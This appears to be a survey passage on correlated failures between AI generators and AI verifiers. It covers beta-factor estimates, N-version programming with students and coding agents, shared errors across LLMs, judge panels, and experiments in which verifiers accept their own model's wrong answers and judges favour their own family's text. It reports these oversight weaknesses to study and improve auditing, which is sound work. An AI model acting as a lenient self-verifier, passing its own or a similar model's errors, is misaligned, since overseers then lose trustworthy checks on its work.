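Removing a shared part while holding q fixed can lower c and r but never raise them, which is why Ghanem and Al-Bander rank the substrate grades as they do. This reasoning depends on the model's assumption that only shared parts make misses correlate. The model also overstates the floor if two parts fail through one mechanism, and nobody can yet estimate the chances for individual parts.

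### Putting a number on the floor

Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore estimate c from a measured correlation. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that a panel of nine language-model judges from seven families was worth about two independent votes. Solving the effective-votes formula, 9/(1 + 8r) = 2, gives r = 0.4375. If the generator and a verifier each miss 10% of errors, the chance of a joint miss, by the earlier formula for two checkers, is 0.01 + 0.4375 × 0.09, or 4.94%. In the common-shock model, (1 − c)q = p − c, so the same chance is also c + (p − c)²/(1 − c). Setting that equal to 4.94% gives a floor c of about 0.046 and a beta factor of about 0.46.

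For comparison, Ghanem and Al-Bander cite IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic control systems, which gives expected beta factors of roughly 0.005 to 0.05 for diverse programmable electronics. The judges came from seven model families, so Ghanem and Al-Bander conclude that buying models from more vendors leaves much of the common cause of failure in place. Their top substrate grade therefore requires a deterministic check on the most important points.

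The floor, meaning the share of errors that every verifier misses, could be anywhere from zero to 0.046 given the miss rate and pairwise correlation used to calculate it. Ghanem and Al-Bander added this qualification after Taiko Toeda replicated their calculations. The same inputs also fit a model with no floor, in which difficulty varies smoothly from error to error. Both this smooth model and the common-shock model predict that two systems jointly miss 4.94% of errors. The common-shock model predicts 4.65% for three systems and 4.64% for nine, while the smooth model predicts 3.20% and 0.94%. A third model, with a floor of 1%, predicts 3.33% for three systems, so it would be hard to tell a small floor from none even by testing three systems.

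Kohli's results favour the smooth model. The judges were wrong on 32.5% of items on average, not 10%, and the mean correlation was 0.39. With those values, the common-shock model predicts that all nine judges would be wrong on 15.8% of items, and a smooth Beta distribution of difficulty predicts 4.7%. Kohli observed 5.1%. The floor for this panel can hardly be higher than 5.1%, so the beta factor is at most about 0.16. That upper limit is still three times the top of the range for electronics, but the judges were classifying short texts, and their beta factor may not carry over to auditing an agent's work.

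Eckhardt and Lee's theory also predicts correlation without any shared part. In the common-shock model, if two systems share nothing, c is zero and their misses are independent. But in the earlier example with the hard 10%, the correlation between two checkers is 0.33 with no shared part. Under the common-shock model, that correlation would come from shared parts and imply a floor of 2.3%, yet five such checkers would jointly miss only 0.3%. Finding no shared parts is therefore weak evidence that errors are independent, and a high correlation doesn't establish that the systems share a faulty part. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept that misses can be correlated without a shared component.

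### A detection rate that nobody measured

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that a conventional internal audit finds 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. In such an audit, a company's own audit team runs a second agent from the generator's model family on the provider's logs. To get this figure, they chose a beta factor for each substrate grade, assumed that every system misses 10% of errors, and worked out how many of the generator's misses a single verifier would catch.

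| Substrate grade | Beta factor | Source of the value | Share of the generator's misses caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | Assumption | 9.9% |
| 1 | 0.70 | Assumption | 29.0% |
| 2 | 0.46 | Calibration on the nine judges | 50.9% |
| 3 | 0.05 | Top of the IEC 61508 range | 85.9% |

Ghanem and Al-Bander also assume that an internal team reports 60% of the faults its agent catches, so the result is 0.6 × 9.9%, or 5.9%. It ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% if the beta factor runs from 0.80 to 0.95 and the reporting rate from 40% to 80%. The audit scores zero for half of the fault types, including an operator who rewrites the log afterwards, because they assume that a provider's log can't reveal them. The model leaves out testing by the human auditors. It also has no penalty for false alarms, so a verifier that flagged everything would score very well. Ghanem and Al-Bander write that readers should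 take the numbers as "consequences of the model and nothing more."

The beta factor of 0.90 for a shared model is the value that most needs measuring. In Sion and April's experiment, the generator's own tests missed a planted fault in 34 of 230 trials, after rescoring to correct a defect in the test runner. A verifier using the same model in a fresh context caught at least 25 of those 34, or 74%, compared with the table's value of about 10% for grade 0. The comparison is loose because the generator had implemented the relevant rules correctly but had not tested them, so there was no misreading for the verifier to share. Still, the gap suggests that, for some kinds of error, a shared model causes far fewer common misses than a beta factor of 0.90 implies.

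Even if the chosen values were right, the overall grade would be a rough guide. An internal team that uses a different vendor's model, a deterministic check and attested records has grades of 1, 3 and 3, so its audit gets the lowest, a 1. In the model, this audit detects 51.6% of the fault type it handles worst. An audit with a 2 on every axis gets a 2 but detects only 45.8%. Across all 64 combinations of grades, averaging overstates this worst-case detection 92.2% of the time, while taking the lowest grade overstates it 26.6% of the time. Multiplying the grades overstates it only 15.6% of the time but understates it more often. Ghanem and Al-Bander keep the lowest grade as the overall grade partly because it is easy to read, and require auditors to publish all three grades beside it. They had suggested requiring at least a 2 on every axis for high-risk systems, but now call such thresholds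 placeholders.

### What the inventory leaves out

An auditor needs a list of shared parts to grade them, and outsiders can rarely complete it. Developers of commercial models seldom publish all their training data, so an overlap there can stay hidden. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore cap the substrate grade at 1 if either side withholds its lineage (the record of its model and other components), because "unknown is not independent." They expect vendors to object but consider the cap the cautious default.

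The cap's effect depends on what counts as lineage. Ghanem and Al-Bander's list of components includes fine-tuning and alignment data, but not the much larger body of text a model first learns language from. Their protocol records alignment data only "where disclosed." On this reading, two models from different vendors can earn a 2 despite a large hidden overlap in training. If undisclosed training data did trigger the cap, hardly any pair of commercial models could score above 1, and the grade would no longer distinguish between them. The scheme also relies on the parties to disclose their components truthfully.

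An honest disclosure can still be wrong. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a guardrail package that silently loaded only part of its rules, so its name and version did not match what was running. They now ask auditors to record the configuration in use at run time.

A verifier made only of hand-written code shares no model with the generator. It may still read the same records through the same connector, and if the connector cuts off long lists, both systems miss the same entries. The person who wrote the verifier and the person who configured the generator may also have worked from the same mistaken specification, which would not appear in an inventory of software.

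Such a verifier can earn the top substrate grade while examining almost nothing. Ghanem and Al-Bander reply that the grade measures independence and that coverage needs a separate rule. Under their declared-scope rule, every record that supports a conclusion must show whether the observation finished, what it covered, and what it excluded and why. Without that information, the conclusion can extend only to what somebody observed, because "unknown scope is not coverage." In the payment case, the generator would have had to report that it tested retries within one session. A reader who knew the specification could then have noticed that nobody had tested a retry after a new login. If a verifier's performance has been measured, the auditor must also report its detection and false-alarm rates together.

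The scheme further assumes that the parties do not collude in ways the grades fail to cover.

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose replacing their chosen values with measurements. Researchers would plant known faults in agents, have verifiers at every substrate grade audit those agents, estimate a beta factor for each kind of fault, and test whether the grades predict it. Each panel would need at least three verifiers with the same substrate, because the competing models give the same results for pairs. The study has not been done, and the beta factor for AI auditors remains unmeasured.

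## Experiments on whether different models fail on the same inputs

Several experiments have measured how often different systems fail on the same inputs. Researchers give each system the same tasks, without letting the systems interact, and record which tasks each one gets wrong. They then compare the number of joint failures with the number expected from each system's failure rate if failures were independent.

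### Twenty-seven programmers

In N-version programming, several teams write programs to the same specification, the programs run in parallel, and the system uses the majority output. Predictions of this method's reliability assumed that the programs would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption.

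Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system. Each program takes radar data, evaluates 15 geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have filtered out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with a reference program's.

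The programs were very reliable individually. Six of the 27 never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of inputs. But joint failures were far more common than they would be if the programs failed independently, and the difference was significant at the 99% confidence level. On some inputs, eight programs failed together.

Supporters of N-version programming objected that a stricter development process would have prevented most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a NASA group under Eckhardt, co-author of the theory of unequal difficulty, had reached the same conclusion with 20 programs developed through a process much closer to the one the critics favoured. They also stressed that they had rejected only the assumption of independence. Majority voting among three programs reduced the average failure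 rate from 0.07% of inputs for a single program to 0.004%, but the rate would have been at most about 0.00015% if the programs had failed independently.

Many of the faults that caused programs to fail on the same inputs seemed unrelated, and some were in entirely different parts of the programs. A reviewer who compared only the faults, and not the inputs that trigger them, could overestimate how independent two programs are.

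### Coding agents with the same specification

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. Each of 23 models, running in one of five agent tools such as Claude Code or Codex, made one attempt at the original specification in each of three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 acceptance tests.

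On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, and the worst failed 10,469 times. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, 3.7 times the 115 expected if failures were independent. This ratio understates how closely the failures match. The published counts fit a pattern in which 18 programs all fail on the same 419 inputs and two others fail together on another ten. With independent failures, three or more programs should fail together on fewer than one input in the million.

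Using a different agent tool or language did little to stop programs from failing on the same inputs. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 34 of the 52 pairs from the same tool, 87 of the 158 pairs from different tools, and 81 of the 146 pairs in different languages. The exception was Codex, which produced no program that passed the acceptance tests and later failed.

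Most of the faults were in two conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0,0), (10,0) and (5,1), the smallest circle containing them has a radius of 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this fault can therefore report that the points don't fit when they do.

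Two other conditions exposed an ambiguity. A program can test an angle directly or test the angle measured the other way round. The two tests are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the specification requires a comparison function that treats nearly equal numbers as equal, so the tests can disagree close to the threshold. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits the angle errors better than the circle errors, where the requirement is clear but the programs get the geometry wrong. Clearer wording might help prevent the circle errors too, but a verifier could also catch them by checking the programs against the existing specification.

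### What three-way voting gained

Ron and colleagues also formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and let each group vote. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 11,844 groups never failed. Whether this improvement reflects diversity among the programs depends on how many of them were individually faultless.

| Programs in the group that ever failed | Groups | Groups that never failed |
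|---|---|---|
| None | 2,925 | 2,925 |
| One | 7,371 | 7,371 |
| Two or three | 7,000 | 1,548 |

Any group of three programs with at least two faultless ones has a correct majority on every input, whether or not programs tend to fail on the same inputs. Such groups make up 10,296 of the 11,844 that never failed. Voting was still useful in the 7,371 groups with one faulty program, because a developer might not have known which program to distrust. But only the 7,000 groups with two or three faulty programs test whether different programs fail on different inputs, and just 22% of those never failed.

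A single outlier also accounts for much of the fall in the mean. The program with 10,469 failures contributes 218 to the single-program average of 387, and almost any two partners outvote it on most of those inputs. Without that program, and assuming the pattern of 18 programs, the mean would fall from 173 for single programs to about 123 for groups of three. In this experiment, voting works well against faults peculiar to one program but poorly against the common fault. A program drawn at random fails on the 419 shared inputs 37.5% of the time, and a random group of three still fails on them 31% of the time.

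### An overlap score for 224 problems

The repetition used only one specification and one program per combination, so it cannot show how much the result depends on the problem or on chance. In a much larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt and five attempts at each combination. They chose problems that were neither too easy nor too hard for earlier models and discarded the 40.8% of programs that failed three basic tests.

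For each pair of programs, they compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected by chance. If two programs fail Fᵢ and Fⱼ of T tests, and each program's failures are equally likely to fall on any test, the expected overlap is

E = FᵢFⱼ / T

The score Z is the observed overlap minus E, divided by the standard deviation that chance would produce. Suppose one program fails four of ten tests and another fails five. The expected overlap, E, is two, with a standard deviation of 0.82. If the second program fails all four tests that the first fails, Z is 2.4. A score of zero means the observed overlap equals the overlap that chance predicts, and a negative score means the programs tend to fail different tests.

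The average Z was 2.04 on ordinary tests, and 65.9% of pairs overlapped significantly more than expected by chance. On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, the average rose to 3.39. Most of this rise comes from the larger number of edge cases, although Nogueira and colleagues interpret it as stronger correlation on difficult inputs. Z equals the ordinary correlation between the two failure records multiplied by √(T − 1), where T is the number of tests. With ten ordinary tests and about 20.6 edge cases per problem, the averages correspond to correlations of roughly 0.68 and 0.77.

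Unequal difficulty also raises the score. Suppose ten of twenty tests are easy and no program fails them, and each program fails five of the ten hard tests at random. The formula predicts an overlap of 1.25, but the average will be 2.5, even though the programs don't influence each other or share any particular mistake. This excess corresponds to the extra term in Eckhardt and Lee's theory. Nogueira and colleagues scored ordinary tests and edge cases separately to reduce this effect, but difficulty still varies within each group. A high Z therefore means that joint failures are common, but it doesn't identify the cause. The cause may not matter to a developer who only needs to know how often two programs will fail together, but it does matter when deciding whether a different model would help.

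### How much of the possible gain voting captured

The same experiment measured how much the overlap in failures reduces the benefit of voting. Reliability, the share of programs or voting groups that pass every test for a problem, rose from an average of 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. These gains were 43% and 44% of what independent failures would have allowed. For groups drawn from a single model, the figures were only 27% and 24%. Mixing languages or prompts had less effect than mixing models.

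The calculation of the possible gain also assumes that all tests are equally hard, so it probably overstates what independent programs could achieve on these problems. The comparison between one model and several is more informative because both results rely on the same assumption. In groups of three programs, each of the twelve models gained a larger share of the possible improvement from partnering with other models than from more copies of itself.

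But a more diverse group of models was not always more reliable. The best pair, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached a reliability of 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98. The pair that overlapped least, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved the largest share of the possible gain, at 0.59 for three programs. A developer choosing a partner for a strong model therefore has to weigh how different the partner is against how much weaker it is.

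The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs for fifteen of the problems. In one problem, 34 programs showed 16 different patterns of failed tests, but most made the same mistake of relying on totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on where the values were. Because one kind of fault can make programs fail on different tests, low overlap on a test suite is weak evidence that two models reason differently. Knight and Leveson had found the reverse case, in which different faults made programs fail on the same inputs.

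### Models that choose the same wrong answer

If two programs fail on the same input but give different wrong outputs, comparing the outputs reveals that at least one is wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer, using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on the smaller leaderboard, where random choice would give 33%. On the larger one, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

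Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but accuracy had a larger effect on the smaller leaderboard. Kim and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies. Coming from the same company adds about 2 percentage points. For two models from different companies that are both one standard deviation more accurate than average, the regression predicts about 74%. Some of this agreement could come from mistakes in the answer key, since two accurate models that both gave the right answer would then be counted as sharing an error.

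A list of shared parts can miss a close relationship between two models. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. An auditor who compared only the vendors' names would have judged the models independent.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion about accuracy with a different measure. Their score for the similarity of two models is

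κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. If two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions, their expected agreement is 65.3%, so if they actually agree on 75%, κ is 0.28. The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option, not just its final choice. Two models that choose different wrong answers count as disagreeing, whereas they would count as agreeing under a score based only on right and wrong.

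Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they doubt that difficulty explains the trend.

In the programming experiment, by contrast, stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. Nogueira and colleagues suggest that stronger models avoid simple mistakes that weaker ones share. In the problems they inspected, four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs that ran too slowly, and the strongest models wrote none. The programming experiment also measured which tests a program fails, whereas the multiple-choice experiments measured which answer a model gives. These results don't settle whether more capable verifiers will share more errors with the systems they check. Both multiple-choice papers date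 from 2025, so they don't cover later models.

### Panels of judges

Kohli tested nine judges on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and counted the majority label of 100 human annotators as correct. Together, the nine judges were worth about two independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

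To see whether difficulty explained the correlation, Kohli sorted the items into three groups by how much the human annotators disagreed, then simulated each judge's votes independently using its error rate within each group. The simulation predicted that the majority vote would be 94% accurate, but the real panel reached 72%. Differences in difficulty between the groups explained only 6.8% of the shortfall, or 13.5% when Kohli used ten groups.

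This is good evidence that the models share errors beyond what human disagreement predicts, but it does not rule out unequal difficulty, since some sentences may be easy for people and hard for most models. More than half of the errors on items that all nine judges got wrong were incorrect verdicts of "contradiction", although only 16.5% of the correct labels were contradictions. A shared interpretation of that label could explain many of the joint errors.

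When the nine judges had to choose the better of two responses, they were again equivalent to only two independent votes. The panel was right 92.7% of the time, while its best member alone was right 95.5% of the time. Asking the judges to reason step by step before classifying the sentences raised the average correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46.

Choosing judges from different families helped little. The average correlation was 0.39 between judges from different families and about 0.44 within a family. The three most similar pairs each paired models from different companies, and the closest were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the panel's worth fell to 1.93 votes, because the more accurate judges tended to err on the same items.

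*SynthAVE* (2026), on automatic labelling for online shops, reports a larger gap between same-family and cross-family correlations. Across 21 judge configurations, the correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families, and the panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. It outperformed every individual judge, which Kohli's panel did not do on most tasks. The configurations vary the prompt as well as the model, which may explain why judges within a family were so alike. A new family can therefore add more than a new prompt, but it did not come close to adding an independent vote in either panel.

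### Repeating a task and checking an answer

All these correlations are between systems in the same role. The experiments with programs and multiple-choice questions compare possible generators, and Kohli's experiment compares possible verifiers. None of these experiments measures how often a verifier misses a particular generator's errors.

The results for generators apply directly to a verifier that solves the task again and compares answers. Such a verifier passes a wrong output when it makes the same mistake. If the generator's program is one of the 18 that fail on the 419 shared inputs, and the verifier's program is chosen at random from the other 47, the verifier's program will also fail on those inputs 36% of the time. In the other 64% of cases, comparing answers could expose the fault, but only if the tests include one of the 419 inputs. A random test has about a 1 in 2,400 chance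 of using one of them, so a verifier that ran 200 random tests would usually miss the fault even if its own program were correct on every input.

Kim and colleagues used one model as a judge, marking other models' answers against its own. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company, because a shared wrong answer counted as right. It also lowered the scores of models more accurate than the judge, because a right answer counted as wrong whenever the judge's was wrong.

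A model may make different errors when it checks an output than when it attempts the task itself. A model that would have drawn the wrong circle might still notice the error when it compares the formula with the specification, or when it tries three points nearly in a line. Another model might have solved the problem correctly alone but accept incorrect code from the generator because it looks plausible. Experiments that only compare separate attempts at the task don't measure either effect.

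Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether answers from 39 models were right or wrong, without showing the judges the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.65 after adjusting for the accuracy of the model being marked. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as right but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

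This suggests that similar models are more lenient with each other, but it doesn't show that similarity is the cause. According to the paper, a causal test would require making a model less similar without making it less capable. The marks also combine correct approvals with false acceptances, so they don't show what share of wrong answers each judge passed.

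## Experiments that change the verifier's model or its context

To find out whether a verifier fails to detect its own model's errors, researchers need to have different verifiers check the same answers known to be wrong.

### Every verifier on every generator's errors

In a crossed design, every verifier judges every generator's outputs. Suppose two models, A and B, each generate answers and then check both sets. The table gives the share of wrong answers that each verifier accepts.

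| | Wrong answers from A | Wrong answers from B |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier A | 80% | 50% |
| Verifier B | 50% | 20% |

Neither model A nor model B has a special weakness for its own errors. A accepts 80% of its own wrong answers and only 50% of B's, but B also accepts more of A's wrong answers than of its own. A's errors are harder to catch and A is the more lenient verifier, which together explain all four acceptance rates.

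A gain from switching models can mislead for the same reason. If B replaces A as the checker of A's answers, the share of wrong answers accepted falls from 80% to 50%. But B also accepts 30 points fewer of its own wrong answers than A does, even though A is the independent verifier in that case. The gain therefore comes from B being a stricter or more capable verifier. A developer who credited it to independence might switch to another model that is weaker than A and catch fewer errors.

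Now suppose B accepted only 20% of A's wrong answers, the same share as of its own. A's errors would then be no harder for B than B's own, and something else would have to explain why A accepts so many of them. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the result depends on the particular pairing and not just on the verifier and the generator separately. One way to measure it uses the odds of acceptance, which are the chance that a verifier accepts a wrong answer divided by the chance that it rejects it:

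log-odds of acceptance = leniency of the verifier + difficulty of the generator's errors + own-model term

The own-model term applies only when the verifier and the generator are the same model. It is usually reported as an odds ratio, which is 1 if a verifier treats its own model's errors like other models' errors. The ratio is 1 in the table and 4 in the altered version, although with two models researchers cannot tell how much of that comes from A and how much from B. With more models, they can estimate a ratio for each verifier.

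A ratio of 1 doesn't establish statistical independence. Two models can treat each other's errors exactly like their own and still miss many of the same ones, because some errors are hard for every model to detect.

### Models that accept their own wrong answers

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran this test on six vision-language models. The models answered questions about medical images from five datasets. The researchers collected 20,394 wrong answers and had all six models judge each one. Each verifier worked in a fresh context, and its instructions did not reveal which model had written the answer.

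All six verifiers accepted their own model's wrong answers more readily than their leniency and the difficulty of the errors predict. The odds ratios ranged from 2.32 to 8.53, so a verifier that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept between 70% and 90% of its own. The analysis also controlled for each verifier's difficulty with particular questions, so that is unlikely to explain the result. The verifiers weren't told which model had written each answer, so the effect must come from differences in the answers' content or style.

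Every verifier in the experiment had a fresh context, so this result is direct evidence that a fresh context does not make a model independent of itself. In a related test, the researchers took 1,503 wrong answers and asked the same model to solve the questions again without seeing those answers. It found the right answer in 8.3% of cases, and in 75.7% it repeated the original error or gave an answer compatible with it. A verifier that solved each question again and compared the results therefore did worse than one that only judged the answer it was shown. Across the five datasets, the verifier that solved the questions again accepted 83% to 95% of wrong answers, compared with 68% to 76% for the one that only judged them.

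Jin and colleagues then changed the procedure and kept the model. Their method, MirageCheck, rechecks answers that the verifier has accepted:

1. The model answers the question again without seeing the original answer.
2. It turns the disagreement between the two answers into a narrow question about the image, such as whether a mark is on the left or the right.
3. In a fresh context, it answers that narrow question without seeing either of the two answers.
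4. It decides which of the two answers the observation supports, without knowing which was the original.

The share of wrong answers accepted fell from 73% to 40%, but the published averages imply that the share of right answers accepted also fell, from 84% to 62%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, rose only from 55.5% to 61.2%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

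False acceptances did more damage when the verdict went back to the generator as feedback. After five rounds of checking and revising, the models had corrected fewer than 6% of the initially wrong answers, and between 67% and 96%, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and still accepted. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%, because revision changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. With MirageCheck in the loop, accuracy stayed at about 41%.

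These were small models that could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones, and none of them used tools. The researchers chose medical images partly because models accept wrong answers unusually often on them. In a smaller comparison, five models accepted 22 to 34 percentage points more wrong answers on medical images than on general ones. The odds ratios are therefore good evidence that a model can be especially likely to accept its own errors, but they don't reliably indicate how strong this tendency is in a capable agent that can run code.

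### Strong generators make errors that are hard to catch

Verifiers catch a much smaller share of errors when the generator is stronger. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and then had each model judge solutions from all 15. To compare generators fairly, they counted caught errors only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The two Qwen models come from the same developer, which may have contributed to this gap but can't be the main reason for it, because the share caught fell as generators got stronger for nearly every verifier and in all three subjects.

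Zhou and colleagues suggest that weak models' errors are easier to detect because these models contradict themselves or make obvious slips, while strong models reason consistently from an early mistake. When the researchers used another model to look for surface errors, it found fewer in the stronger generators' solutions.

Verifiers that were better at solving the problems also tended to be better at checking them, most clearly on medium-difficulty problems. But a better verifier helped little with strong generators. GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B each raised the accuracy of the retained answers by at most about 10 points.

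This makes it harder to compare a model that checks itself with one that checks others. Lu, Teehan and colleagues made that comparison in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), using 37 models on nine tasks, from Sudoku to graduate-level science. Each model checked its own answers, answers from other models in its family, and answers from models in other families. Their measure, verifier gain, is the accuracy of the answers the verifier accepts minus the accuracy of all the generator's answers. If a generator is right 60% of the time and a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, 82% of accepted answers are right, so the gain is 22 points.

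Gains were largest when models checked answers from other families and smallest when they checked their own. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. For 12 of the models, the researchers also measured how similar each pair's solutions were by converting the text into lists of numbers and comparing them. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers from generators whose solutions resembled their own, both within and across families.

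These results compare averages and don't estimate the interaction. When a strong model checks its own answers, it is checking a strong generator, while the models it checks from other families are weaker on average. Given what Zhou and colleagues found, it would accept more of its own wrong answers even if it had no special difficulty detecting them. The similarity result may have the same problem, because two accurate models will often write similar solutions. Verifier gain also shrinks as generators improve, because there are fewer wrong answers to remove. If the generator in the example were right 90% of the time, the gain from the same verifier would be only 6 points.

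Lu and colleagues offer another reason why strong models gain little from checking themselves. They searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of solutions from the Qwen3 models and 73% from the DeepSeek models, compared with 1% to 2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has already checked its work while solving the problem, it has missed the remaining errors once, and a second check will catch fewer of them. The later gates in Han's chains catch fewer errors for the same reason.

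Gains were also higher on Sudoku, logic and mathematics than on questions of fact. A person can check a completed Sudoku grid without knowing how to solve the puzzle, but checking a fact usually takes the same knowledge as supplying it. Reading a medical scan is more like checking a fact, which may be why solving the question again helped so little in the experiment by Jin and colleagues.

*Beyond Self-Checking* (2026) describes a system that assigns each generator a verifier whose results correlate weakly with its own. Among nine models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the correlation averaged 0.54 between models from different families and 0.77 within a family. If those figures cover both right and wrong answers, part of the correlation is agreement on right answers. If they are correlations between errors, even 0.54 is far from independence, because a panel of any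 size with that correlation is equivalent to at most 1.9 independent votes. The system answered 52.2% of the questions correctly, 7.4 points more than its best member. It also assembled new answers from parts of earlier ones, so cross-checking alone doesn't account for that gain.

### Preferring a text is different from missing its errors

A judge can prefer its own model's writing and still detect errors in it. Preference experiments usually have a judge choose the better of two texts, and do not measure how many wrong answers it accepts.

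*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that judges favored text from their own model family. Judges from Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi compared pairs of answers in both orders, and no model judged its own text. On average, a family's answers received 6.7 points more support from that family's judge than from the other three judges. A simpler statistic, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, mostly tracked answer quality. It suggested a bias of 16 points for Qwen, whose answers were the best, and none for Yi, whose answers were the worst. When the researchers held the answers fixed and changed the judge, Qwen and Yi each showed a preference of 7.6 points.

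Judges also assigned a higher probability to the words in their own family's text. Adjusting for this cut the estimated preference by 61%. Much of the preference may therefore come from familiar wording. A developer could make the wording less familiar by having another model rewrite the text before the judge reads it.

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, found no clear preference among judges for text from their own model. The paper reanalyses an earlier experiment in which five models chose between a person's and a model's description of the same product, research paper or film. The models generally favoured text written by a model, but they favoured their own by only 1.9 points more than the other results predict, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The design would very probably have detected a five-point preference, but could easily have missed a three-point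 one. This finding is compatible with that of Awuni and colleagues, who set models' texts against each other, where a small difference in style might decide the choice. In the reanalysed experiment, the alternative was always written by a person.

Jin and colleagues tried to directly separate preference from missed errors. They had the six verifiers judge 1,200 answers, half right and half wrong. On average, verifiers favoured their own model's answers in both groups, and the advantage was 7.1 points larger for wrong answers. Jin and colleagues conclude that a general liking for their own answers cannot fully explain why the models accept their own errors.

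That conclusion depends on how one measures the advantage. Doubling the odds of acceptance raises a 50% acceptance rate to 67%, but a 90% rate only to 95%. Because verifiers accept right answers more often than wrong ones, the same change in odds adds more percentage points for wrong answers. When the researchers compared odds, the advantage was larger for right answers with four of the six verifiers, and the difference between right and wrong answers was not significant for any single verifier. The models may simply be lenient towards everything they write. Such leniency still increases false acceptances, but it also reduces false rejections, and a developer could offset some of it by making the verifier stricter.

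### Two reviews by one model, or one each by two models

Song tested both a fresh context and a different model on longer pieces of work. According to the run logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 artifacts in Korean (ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts) and, in separate sessions, planted five errors in each. Reviewers listed the problems they found, and a program matched the lists against the 150 planted errors.

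A fresh context made little difference in Song's experiment, which scored reviewers by F1. This measure combines the share of planted errors that a reviewer finds with the share of its findings that match a planted error. Opus scored 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the session where it had written the artifact, a difference that was not significant. The reviewer in the new session also did not see the original request, so the fresh context was not the only change. Asking Opus to review its work a second time in the same conversation lowered the score to 21.7%.

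Combining two models made a larger difference. When Song paired different runs, one Opus review in a new session and one GPT-5.4 review together found 44.7% to 56.7% of the 150 errors (up to 85), while two Opus reviews found 30.0% to 42.7% (up to 64). Every mixed pair found more errors than any Opus pair. But these pairs reuse the same few reviews, and the Opus reviews varied widely, individually finding 56, 37 and 29 errors.

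GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. One GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, as many as the two Opus reviews combined. On the 29 artifacts with complete data, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. The two models also missed many of the same errors. In the run behind the 56.7% figure, Opus missed 94 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If those misses had been independent, the models would have had about 54 in common, but they had 65, a correlation of about 0.31.

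A different model also makes errors of its own. By Song's count, 9.4% of the false alarms from other companies' models came from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, and most of these were claims that a tool or feature in the artifact did not exist. Song sorted the false alarms by keyword and did not validate the result, so the figure is rough.

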